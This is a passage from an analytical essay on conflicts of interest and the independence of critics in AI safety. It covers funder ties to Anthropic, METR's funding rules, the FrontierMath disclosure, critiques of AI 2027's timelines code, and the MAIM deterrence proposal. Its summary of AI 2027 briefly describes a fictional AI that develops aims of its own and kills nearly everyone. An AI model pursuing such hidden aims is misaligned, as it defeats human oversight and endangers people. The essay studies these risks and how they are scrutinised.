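Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Joe Carlsmith, another senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, left for Anthropic that November to help design the character of its Claude models (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Open Philanthropy's best-known forecast of when powerful AI would arrive, now works for METR. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in its conflict-of-interest policy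 that many of its staff had close personal ties to organisations that benefited from its grants.

Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn is another investor who funds scrutiny of AI companies. He led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021 and finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended grants to METR. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, he is also the main funder of SaferAI, which scores AI companies on safety, and an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board. SaferAI has cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, but still ranks the company first. The cuts are evidence that SaferAI is not simply captured. The ranking is harder to interpret, because it may reflect these ties or Anthropic may deserve it.

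*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps many more of these links. Bak-Coleman was responding to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations whose open letter said AI companies should use evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". He found that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities help create evaluators, and staff move among all three. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight and previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy.

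A map of these ties shows who could influence whom, but not how strongly. A job someone left years ago, for example, matters much less than shares they still own. Such a map would probably be dense for any technical field with a few hundred specialists.

### How METR pays for its work

METR has tried harder than most to avoid these ties. It takes no compensation for evaluating companies' models, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. Its published list of donors includes the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK's AI Security Institute, but not Coefficient Giving. In August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

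METR has also tightened its rules on donations. Barnes wrote in an earlier fundraising appeal, posted in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half its funding. It now refuses all donations made by or at the direction of employees of frontier AI companies, according to METR's *Why donate?*. This rule could cost METR a lot of money because many of Anthropic's staff are newly rich.

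Some indirect links remain. Gyges points out that Open Philanthropy funded the research centre from which METR split off, and that METR recently received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects the money was meant for METR all along but admits to having no proof. METR has also disclosed that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff.

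Accepting payment can also be defensible. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says evaluators should be fairly paid, as they are in established industries. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it but says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also says its evaluators should not own shares in the company. Pooled funding would help most if somebody other than the companies chose the evaluators, because the evaluators would then have no client to please.

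### Cremer and Kemp's account of pressure

Much of the field's money and many of its staff come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. The best-known complaint about pressure on its critics came from Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, then researchers at Oxford and Cambridge. Their paper *Democratising Risk* (2021) argued that the study of human extinction relied on a "techno-utopian approach", which treats the loss of a vast, technologically advanced future as the main thing to avoid. They thought a small group with unusual moral views should not define catastrophic risk for everyone else.

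Cremer and Kemp's criticism was uninvited. In a post on the movement's online forum, they wrote that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. They said that some senior scholars had tried to stop them publishing, largely for fear of offending funders, and had warned that people who criticised the movement's central figures could lose grants. Cremer and Kemp did not know whether this fear was justified. Nick Beckstead, who had recently left Open Philanthropy to run FTX's foundation, replied that the paper would not count against them in his funding decisions.

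This is one side's account, and the colleagues are unnamed. Some readers thought the paper was weak, which would also explain why colleagues advised against publishing it. But fear of losing funding could have stopped the paper even if no funder would have punished anyone, and less determined authors may have given way. Cremer and Kemp asked the movement to rely less on a few rich donors, protect whistleblowers and pay for critical work.

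### Prizes for criticism

In June 2022 a contest on the Effective Altruism Forum offered $100,000 for criticism of effective altruism. It drew more than 300 entries, and most of the judges came from organisations within the movement. One top prize went to Alex Bates, a health economist, who found that the charity evaluator GiveWell did not properly account for uncertainty in its cost-effectiveness model. Another went to Jennifer Lin, who questioned the assumptions behind Ajeya Cotra's AI forecast for Open Philanthropy.

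Zvi Mowshowitz had complained that July that the contest's instructions steered people towards criticism that accepted the movement's basic premises. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied that organisations often enjoy sweeping criticism because it threatens nobody in particular, and that specific criticism hurts more. The top prizewinning entries were consistent with both points. Bates and Lin found flaws that an organisation could check and correct, but neither asked whether a few donors should have so much power. FTX, founded by one of the largest of those donors, went bankrupt about six weeks after the results came out.

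In September 2022 FTX's foundation announced a bolder contest. It published its staff's probabilities on several questions about AI and offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who moved them past stated thresholds. This was an unusually good safeguard against a contest held only for show, because the foundation had said in advance what would count as changing its mind. FTX's bankruptcy ended the contest before the foundation could award the prizes.

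Open Philanthropy ran a smaller version in 2023, with $225,000 for essays that informed a panel of its own staff. It asked how likely AI able to do nearly all human work was to exist by 2043, and how likely such AI was to cause a catastrophe if it arrived by 2070. The panel's estimates beforehand ranged from about 10 to 45% on the first question and about 5 to 50% on the second.

All six winners argued in some way that transformative AI would arrive later or carry less risk. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, for example, based their case on interest rates. If investors expected AI to make everyone much richer soon, or to kill everyone, people would save less and interest rates would rise. Long-term rates were low, so either transformative AI was unlikely within about 30 years or investors were badly wrong.

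Open Philanthropy paid people to argue that one of its main causes was less urgent than it thought. But it published no new estimates with the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the essays changed its mind. It has since moved the other way, and the head of its AI grantmaking now expects powerful AI sooner, largely because models have improved rapidly. That progress is a good reason to disagree with the winners, so the shift doesn't show that anyone ignored them in 2023.

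In January 2023 an anonymous group published a long essay, *Doing EA Better*, on the same forum. *Doing EA Better* argued that effective altruism welcomed "shallow" criticism, which suggests technical adjustments, but resisted "deep" criticism of its assumptions and of who holds power. The group stayed anonymous because its members feared for their careers and their chances of getting grants. Many readers approved of the essay, and Coefficient Giving's 2025 appeal for more funders accepted part of its criticism. The structural change it wanted has mostly not happened, since one organisation still provided about 72% of the listed AI safety money two years later.

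### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. On December 20 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. The same day, Epoch added to its paper an acknowledgement that OpenAI had supported the work.

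Few people noticed until January 2025, when a forum user complained that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for it had not known. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, admitted a mistake. He said that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the arrangement until around when o3 launched, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train on them.

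Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement. But people judged the 25% score without knowing that the company had paid for the test and could see many of the answers, and some mathematicians might not have contributed if they had known. That April, Epoch tested the released version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%. This version differed from the one OpenAI had tested, so the gap is not evidence of cheating. Epoch published the lower score, which is some evidence that OpenAI's funding had not captured Epoch.

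The complaint, which Epoch AI had not invited, led to an apology and a fuller explanation. Epoch's *Support us* page now lists its funders and clients, including a Coefficient Giving grant for FrontierMath and paid work for Anthropic and xAI. Coefficient Giving recently recommended another $68 million for Epoch over three years, more than double its support over the previous four years.

### Sponsorship bias in medicine

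Medicine has much better evidence on how sponsorship affects research. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) compared drug and medical device studies by who had paid for them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27% more likely to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. If half of the other studies reported favourable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. The sponsored studies did no worse on most standard measures of quality, so a reader could not have spotted the bias by checking for the usual errors.

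Some of the bias comes from which results get published. Erick Turner and colleagues examined 74 antidepressant trials registered with American regulators, who judged 38 of them positive. Journals published 37 of those 38. Of the other 36, journals published three as negative and 11 in a way that made them look positive, and left 22 unpublished. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, although regulators had judged only 51% of all the trials positive.

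Sponsors can also choose who does the work. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) examined 106 reviews of research on passive smoking. Of the reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of reviews by other authors. The industry may have persuaded some of the authors it had ties with, or found people who already doubted the danger.

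Bak-Coleman uses such cases to ask how people would react if oil companies' shareholders funded the groups that inspected those companies. This is a fair question about trust, but the comparison is less useful for estimating how biased AI safety research is. Medical researchers can estimate sponsor bias by comparing dozens of trials of the same drug under different sponsors. METR is often the only outsider to see the evidence behind a risk report, which leaves no other outside review to compare with its own.

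Moskovitz and Tuna's interests are also more mixed than those of a drug company, which wants its product to look good. They have an investment that gains value when Anthropic does well, but they also fund a field that gets more attention and money when AI looks dangerous. Their influence could make researchers too gentle with Anthropic, too alarmed about AI in general, or both.

### How dependence could shape criticism

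Direct pressure has the least evidence. Cremer and Kemp described colleagues who expected funders to be angry, but no funder who actually was. OpenAI's contract with Epoch is the clearest case of a sponsor restricting what an evaluator could disclose, but it hid OpenAI's funding rather than any of Epoch's findings. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants.

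This absence of evidence is only weakly reassuring, because someone who had given way to a funder would have good reason to keep quiet. But treating it as evidence of suppression would repeat Team B's mistake of taking the lack of evidence for a Soviet anti-submarine system as a sign that one might exist.

Self-censorship is better documented, because METR has described some of its own. In its study of four AI companies in early 2026, it let any company withdraw silently before approving the release of private information. It rarely contested redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR attributed such choices partly to its need for good relations with the companies, though it stood by its conclusions. Leaving out weak claims is normally good practice, but it becomes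 a bias if the reviewer would have kept equally weak claims that flattered the company.

Funders can have a large effect without silencing anyone, simply by choosing whom to support. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of the people who want to study a company's strategy think it is sound. A funder chooses among them, then an employer, then a conference organiser, and at each stage people who approve of the strategy are 1.5 times as likely to be chosen. After three stages, approving speakers outnumber the others by about 3.4 to 1 (1.5³), making up 77% of the total. Each speaker would be sincere, and each selector might think they were judging quality.

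Coefficient Giving's recent changes make its choices matter more. It now sees helping to create organisations it thinks should exist as part of its job. To move faster, it now requires only one person besides the main investigator to approve a typical grant. That may well be right if powerful AI is close, but it leaves fewer people who might notice that the grantees all think alike.

Some of the agreement may have nothing to do with money. People who work on AI safety have mostly read the same arguments, and they joined the field because they found those arguments convincing. More donors would not help much if they had read the same things, just as having several intelligence agencies did not help Israel in 2023.

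The field's defenders can fairly reply that it has paid its critics, and that few outsiders know enough to replace the insiders. Barnes wrote that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at AI companies, because the companies' safety arguments depend on details of how they train their models. This argument is strong for METR's technical reviews but weaker for questions of strategy, such as how rivals respond to Anthropic, which economists and historians could study from public evidence. For example, Halperin and his co-authors needed no access to an AI company to make their argument about interest rates.

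Critics have interests and preconceptions too. Academics who want less money to go through effective altruist charities might receive some of it instead. Bak-Coleman dismisses the idea that AI is about to destroy humanity as a "crank" claim, so he was unlikely to think well of organisations founded to prevent that, but his links are still worth checking.

Coefficient Giving could produce better evidence on selection than now exists. It could count the proposals it receives that criticise its own strategy, and compare how often it funds them with how often it funds other proposals that outside reviewers rate equally highly. A large gap in funding rates would point to bias in its choices. If it received hardly any critical proposals, the cause would more likely be self-censorship or shared assumptions, and a prize for criticism would be a cheap way to find out which.

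## Public attempts to test AI strategies: AI 2027 and the deterrence proposal

Critics can test a strategy without a grant or inside access if it is published in enough detail. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way for states to deter one another from racing to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In April, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published a detailed story of how such a race might go. Outsiders attacked both works, and their criticism had much more effect on the second.

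### Testing AI 2027 before publication

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its programming in early 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. China steals one of its models, and warning signs suggest that OpenBrain's AI has developed aims of its own. In one ending, the company keeps racing and the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and humanity survives.

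Before publication, the AI 2027 team ran about 25 tabletop exercises in which participants played governments, AI companies and the AI itself. It also got comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens in technical AI work.

Writing the story was also a way to test strategies. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, co-author Eli Lifland said the team had tried to write a happy ending that would still work if a pause of two or three months was too short to make the AI safe. They could not find a version of international politics that seemed realistic, so the published happy ending depends on luck. The team later recommended the method in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), which argues that many policy proposals fail once someone tries to write a plausible story in which they help.

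The 2027 date got a much weaker test. Lifland said that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so the team changed little after building its forecasting model. The model served mainly to explain the reasoning behind a date the team had already chosen. The exercises were also unlikely to expose a mistake in the date, because somebody has to decide how fast AI improves before the players can react to it.

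### titotal's critique

The first long critique of the model came from a computational physicist who writes as titotal and claims no expertise in AI. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) examines only the forecast for the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the work of a company's best programmers much faster and more cheaply. The AI Futures Project had published the model's code, about 300 lines, so titotal could run it.

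The simpler of the project's two methods extended a trend in METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that an AI completes with a given success rate. The model started at 15 minutes with an 80% success rate and had the horizon double in 4.5 months. In one version, which got a weight of about 40%, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If $T_0$ is the first doubling time, an infinite number of doublings then takes

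$$T_0+0.9\,T_0+0.9^2\,T_0+\dots=\frac{T_0}{1-0.9}=10\,T_0$$

or 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting value. A Reddit user changed the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model still gave 2035 as the median date for a superhuman coder. The forecasters had also treated the 10% as certain, although few numbers in the model mattered more.

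titotal then ran the model backwards. It implied that AI research was moving about two thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had put the gain from AI tools at 3 to 30%. The cause turned out to be a bug. The code raised AI's effect on the speed of research from 1.1 times to 8.5 times by the arrival of the superhuman coder, and at the halfway point it used the geometric mean of those figures, 3.06. Lifland had meant it to average only the gain above 1, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives 1.87. The model therefore had AI speeding up research much too early.

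The project preferred its second method, which supposedly began with a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. titotal found that the code never used the curve, because each forecaster had entered a date by judgment. (titotal at first called the write-up false, then apologised after finding the dates in one of its tables, but still thought it misleading.)

The authors had also publicised a graph of AI 2027's predicted trend that did not come from the model. How accurate the forecast seemed later depended heavily on whether results were compared with the model or the graph. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model but only 0.66 times the pace on the graph.

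### What the authors changed

Lifland replied the same day that the critique would not significantly move the team's median, but later edited the reply to say that it might. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* gave the full answer that December. The team had offered bounties for criticism and paid $500 each to titotal and to Peter Johnson, who had pointed out problems earlier. Correcting the bug moved the median nine months later. All the corrections, including a few of the team's own, moved it from August 2027 to November 2029 on Lifland's assumptions, and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

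The team kept the accelerating curve and now thought it deserved more weight. They argued that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. They replied to the nanosecond example that a much less capable AI would also take longer over its first doublings, so the whole curve should shift later.

That is a good answer to the example, but it makes the forecast depend on how the doubling time changes with ability, and the data then covered only 11 models. titotal had fitted two accelerating curves to the data almost equally well. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other reached a few months. The team said it agreed with this part of the critique and would happily have published it on its own blog.

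Their more basic disagreement was over whether anyone should use such a model. titotal objected to people making life decisions based on it. Lifland replied that someone deciding whether to go to law school is already assuming something about when AI will arrive, and that a flawed model is better than intuition alone. This is reasonable if readers know how flawed the model is, but the polished website and the wrong graph made that hard to see. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Mowshowitz thanked titotal for a careful critique and noted that the authors had already moved their estimates back.

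More than 100 invited commenters had missed the bug, the unused curve and the wrong graph. Most of them probably read the story, not the code, and titotal noted that some had seen only parts of it. Johnson and titotal had the finished model and a reason to distrust it.

The AI 2027 story kept its title and dates. In November 2025 the team added a note that 2027 had been its single most likely year and its median dates were somewhat later.

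Critics who questioned other assumptions had less visible effect. The AI Futures Project's round-up of reactions to *AI 2027* includes an exchange with a YouTube commentator, Philip, who doubted that benchmark scores reflect real work. When Lifland referred him to the forecast, Philip answered that it did not address two of his four concerns and assumed away a third. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that in the story the leading AI gains enormous destructive power while everyone else's defences hardly improve, an objection that correcting the timelines model does not address.

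### Where the forecasts stand in late 2026

For a while events also seemed to support the sceptics' view. In February 2026 Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, estimated that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AI that outperforms top experts from 2028 to about 2030.

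The estimates then moved earlier again. In April, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", including that nobody knew what horizon would amount to full automation. In 2025 one forecaster had used six weeks and another ten years. They added other methods, including one based on how much AI speeds up the companies' own programmers.

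The largest revision came on November 10. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

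The team's main evidence was METR's study of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast. The team reckons that this is five months ahead of AI 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance by November.

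The model was wrong again, this time because its forecast was too slow. But the new forecast relies heavily on one uncertain estimate from METR. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, that estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how hard the test questions were assumed to be. METR also said it would not be surprised by an overall figure as low as 1.3, which would reduce AI's contribution from 1.7 to about 1.24.

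AI 2027 may therefore turn out to be nearly right about the date even though titotal was right about much of its model. titotal's confidence that AI could not set off runaway progress by improving software alone looks less justified now. The criticism of the code is still correct, just as Team B's critics could fault its procedure without knowing what was in the Soviet archives. Anyone could run the 2025 code, but the new forecast is harder to check because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's figures.

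### Deterrence by sabotage

In AI 2027, neither the United States nor China stops the other's AI project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the country falling behind would try. A rival that built superintelligence could dominate every other state if it kept control of the system, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Other states would therefore threaten to sabotage the project, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on datacentres, and the threat would discourage anyone from racing. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

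The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect in an important way. A country with a secure nuclear force can wait until it is attacked and then retaliate. Under MAIM it has to act before the rival's AI is finished, on the basis of a guess about what that AI will be able to do. Sabotage is worthwhile if

$$p\times s\times L>C$$

where $p$ is the chance that the project would otherwise produce superintelligence, $s$ the chance that sabotage would stop it, $L$ the loss if it succeeds and $C$ the cost of attacking, including retaliation. The table uses invented figures, with $L$ at 100 and $C$ at 20.

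| Stage of the rival's project | Chance it succeeds if left alone | Chance sabotage stops it | Expected loss avoided | Worth attacking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10% | 90% | 9 | No |
| Middle | 50% | 60% | 30 | Yes |
| Late | 90% | 10% | 9 | No |

In this example a state would attack only in the middle stage, so it would have to recognise that stage in time. Large datacentres are hard to hide, but a company could move from the middle stage to the late one by improving its software on the same machines. Even METR's staff inside Anthropic, who would usually know more than a foreign intelligence agency, could not say for certain whether the company had crossed its own warning threshold.

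Hendrycks and his co-authors expect spying on AI companies to be relatively easy, and they also propose inspections. But if a company is easy to spy on, its models are also easy to steal, which is one of the dangers their strategy is meant to prevent. If companies improved their security enough to stop theft, rivals would find it harder to tell when to attack.

States would also have to agree on what counts as a dangerous project. The paper singles out "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research with almost no human involvement, and would leave ordinary uses of AI alone. That line is sensible in principle, but companies automate their research gradually, and there may be no particular day on which they cross it. A vague line can still deter a cautious government, but it makes a mistaken attack more likely.

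The most serious objection is that an attack could start a war. Bombing a datacentre in a nuclear-armed country might do the attacker far more harm than the table's figure of 20, in which case the threat would not be credible. A cyberattack would be less risky but might delay the project by only a few weeks. To reduce the risk of war, the proposal recommends that states set out clear escalation protocols, make AI infrastructure more transparent and build datacentres away from cities, according to a summary in the AI Safety Newsletter, which Hendrycks's own organisation publishes. These steps would reduce deaths and misunderstandings, but a government that had lost its most valuable industrial site might still retaliate.

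In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz criticises the deterrence proposal's assumptions but accepts that superintelligence would threaten the power of every state not building it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered such critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that capable states would be inclined to sabotage a threatening project anyway and that stabilising measures could make this less dangerous. This is a strong argument for the measures, but it doesn't show that the threat of sabotage would stop anyone from racing.

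Role-played games offer some evidence on whether states would attack a rival's AI project and whether the threat of attack would deter it. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games about an AI race. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a game in which typically four teams play governments and companies for four or five hours. States that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader. This supports the claim that states would be willing to attack, but it also counts against the claim that the threat deters, because the leader had kept going in those games. Neither point is strong, because the players risk nothing themselves.

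A better game would give each side only partial intelligence about the other's progress and allow either side to strike too early or too late. The umpires would also have to keep destroyed datacentres out of the game, whereas the fleet destroyed in Millennium Challenge was returned to play.

### Why one work changed more than the other

| Test | Who chose the critics | What they could attack | What changed |
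|---|---|---|---|
| Invited review of AI 2027 | The authors | Drafts, in some cases only parts | Hard to trace from outside |
| Tabletop exercises for AI 2027 | The authors | How governments, companies and AI would react | Hard to trace, though the games informed the story |
| titotal's and Johnson's critiques | The critics themselves | The timelines model and its code | Median moved by 27 months, story unchanged |
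| Rebuttals of the deterrence proposal | The critics themselves | The argument and its assumptions | A published defence, central claim unchanged |

The AI 2027 team was unusually willing to correct its mistakes, but it had also made them easy for others to prove. It published its code, and a bug in code leaves little to argue about. It also promised to pay a bounty for errors without choosing who would look for them. The deterrence proposal has no code and gives no probability that the threat of sabotage would work, so its authors can answer every objection without anyone being able to say who won the argument.

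### Amodei's plan for legislation

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive published a strategy with much more immediate consequences, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It offers "an early outline" of a law for the most advanced AI developers, based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and government control over the pace of the most advanced work. The speed limit might be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one.

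The plan would subject AI models to several kinds of outside test, but no commissioned red team, policy game or independent review with its own terms of reference is publicly known to have tested the plan itself. Amodei may well have shown drafts to people outside the company. Calling the plan an early outline invites comments, but it does not oblige anyone to look for flaws or require Amodei to respond to them.

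Amodei writes that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and that Anthropic's record validates its strategy of setting an example for its competitors. Lifland and colleagues think the ideal would be an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A red team could write out month by month what would happen under each proposal if a Chinese company refused to slow down.

Most of the public response has been political. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that Amodei's proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". In economics, this term means that an industry controls the rules or the agency meant to restrain it, which is different from the capture of a red team. Sacks is a political opponent and not a reviewer,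 but his suspicion deserves an answer, and others share it. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) also asks who stands to gain most from the rules.

Compliance costs are usually a larger share of revenue for small companies. If risk assessments and audits cost $50 million a year (an invented figure), a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, and one with $200 million would spend 25%. Anthropic already publishes risk reports and has evaluators in its offices, so those rules would add little to its costs. Amodei presents these voluntary steps as proof that Anthropic believes in the principles. They are some evidence of sincerity, but a company that wanted to raise its rivals' costs might do the same.

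Amodei can reply that the law targets frontier developers, so most small companies would be exempt. That answers much of the objection, but a company approaching the threshold would still face a sudden increase in costs, and Anthropic could benefit from where Congress sets the threshold.

The effect of the waiting period depends on its wording. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead of a rival. If every company has to wait three months after reaching a given level, Anthropic keeps its four-month lead. If only the leading company has to wait, the lead shrinks to one month. Amodei could weaken Sacks's charge considerably by supporting a wait for the leader only. Reviewers, including some from smaller developers, could work out which of the other rules favour Anthropic.

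## What the cases share: mandate, membership and control by the sponsor

If Anthropic commissioned a review of Amodei's plan, it would have to decide whom to choose as reviewers, what to ask them, what to show them and who could publish the result. The table compares these decisions in eight earlier cases.

| Case | Sponsor | Question set | Who chose the members | Access to evidence | Who controlled publication | Duty to respond | Main failure |
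|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team B's objectives panel, 1976 | President's advisory board, with the CIA's director | Does the evidence support a different view of Soviet aims? | The director and the board | Everything Team A saw | The CIA, until the leaks | Each team comments on the other's draft | Advocacy |
| Review of Iraq's aluminium tubes, 2002 | CIA | Are the tubes for centrifuges? | CIA | A selection, for one day | CIA | None | Capture |
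| Pentagon briefing on Iraq and al-Qaeda, 2002 | Wolfowitz | What links exist? | Wolfowitz and Feith's office | The agencies' reports | The Pentagon | None | Advocacy |
| Millennium Challenge, 2002 | Joint Forces Command | Do the new concepts beat a determined enemy? | The command | Whatever the control group passed on | The command | None | Theatre, from July 29 |
| Israel's devil's advocate office, 2023 | Head of Aman | Any estimate | The army | Aman's intelligence | Aman | Analysts answer formal papers in writing (2008 rule) | Disregard |
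| WilmerHale at OpenAI, 2023–24 | Two new directors | What led to Altman's dismissal? | The same directors | 30,000 documents and dozens of interviews | OpenAI | None | Theatre, on whether Altman should stay |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic, 2025–26 | Anthropic | Are the company's claims about risk sound? | Anthropic chose METR | One report at first, later an office in the company | METR, subject to Anthropic's redactions and at one point a veto | None known | None so far, but METR needs Anthropic's permission to continue |
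| titotal on AI 2027, 2025 | None | Is the timelines model sound? | titotal | Published code | titotal | None, though the forecasters replied | None |

In every case but titotal's, the sponsor or its parent organisation picked the critics. Only Team B and the Israeli office had rules requiring a written answer, and those rules applied to analysts, not to the leaders who made the decisions.

Most of these cases are well known because of a failure or a dispute. They can therefore suggest how sponsors influence red teams, but not how often they do.

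### A mandate that leaves out the main question

General Motors and OpenAI both hired law firms to investigate the companies' own conduct. On the Council on Foreign Relations call, Zenko said GM gave its lawyers complete access, and that the lawyers blamed a culture the board had promoted. OpenAI's lawyers also reviewed a great deal of material, but their published findings left open whether Altman was the right person to run the company.

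GM had more reason to allow a broad inquiry because its faulty switches had killed people, Congress was investigating, and a narrow report would have convinced almost nobody. Even so, the lawyers cleared GM's most senior executives.

A mandate can also unintentionally leave out the main question. METR's reviews of Anthropic, for example, cover the company's models but not its strategy of building them. A sponsor can guard against this by writing down the assumption that would do the most damage if false, then checking that the terms of reference allow the team to challenge it. This check would not have been enough in Israel, where the office was free to question anything but does not seem to have questioned the belief that the army would see an attack coming.

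### Selection matters most where evidence is weak

Team B's panels on air defence and on Soviet objectives had the same sponsor, rules and deadline. By Binder's account, the organisers wanted pessimists on all the panels. Yet the air defence panel reached agreement with the agencies, while the objectives panel concluded what its members already believed.

The difference probably lies in the evidence. Suppose one expert starts out 80% sure of a claim and another 20% sure (invented figures). Evidence that is 50 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true would bring them to about 7% and 0.5%, so both would reject it. Evidence that is only twice as likely would leave them at 67% and 11%, still in disagreement. The air defence panel had more data than it could evaluate. The objectives panel was trying to infer what Soviet leaders intended, so its answer depended much more on who its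 members were.

Questions about AI strategy, such as whether rivals would also slow down if one company did, are closer to the objectives panel's problem. Someone sponsoring a red team on these questions should therefore worry more about its membership than someone commissioning a test of a model would.

### Control over access, release and the next contract

METR and titotal both published harsh criticism, but METR depends on Anthropic for access and for permission to publish what it sees. titotal needed nobody's permission, had no contract to lose and could show readers all the code in question.

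Readers therefore can't know what METR might have written if it had nothing to lose. But titotal's freedom depended on the forecasters publishing their code, and an outsider with the same skills could have done very little with Anthropic's risk report.

### What the sponsor hopes to hear

The advisory board behind Team B thought the official estimates were too mild and wanted objections, whereas a company under suspicion usually wants to be cleared. A safeguard such as adding critics can therefore help in one case and do harm in the other. Including declared critics of Altman in OpenAI's inquiry would have made a favourable finding more convincing, but Team B already consisted of critics and needed someone to defend the estimate.

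Readers can allow for the sponsor's control by giving more weight to findings the sponsor did not want. In Anthropic's case that means METR's criticism, while in Team B's it would have meant a report that the estimates were roughly right.

A recent American case resembles Team B. In 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, picked five scientists who question mainstream climate science to review the effects of greenhouse gases. They concluded that warming might do less economic damage than commonly believed. More than 85 scientists published a 459-page rebuttal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). Unlike Team B, this panel was subject to a law against one-sided committees.

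### The "fairly balanced" rule

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and its advice to be free of inappropriate influence from whoever appointed it.

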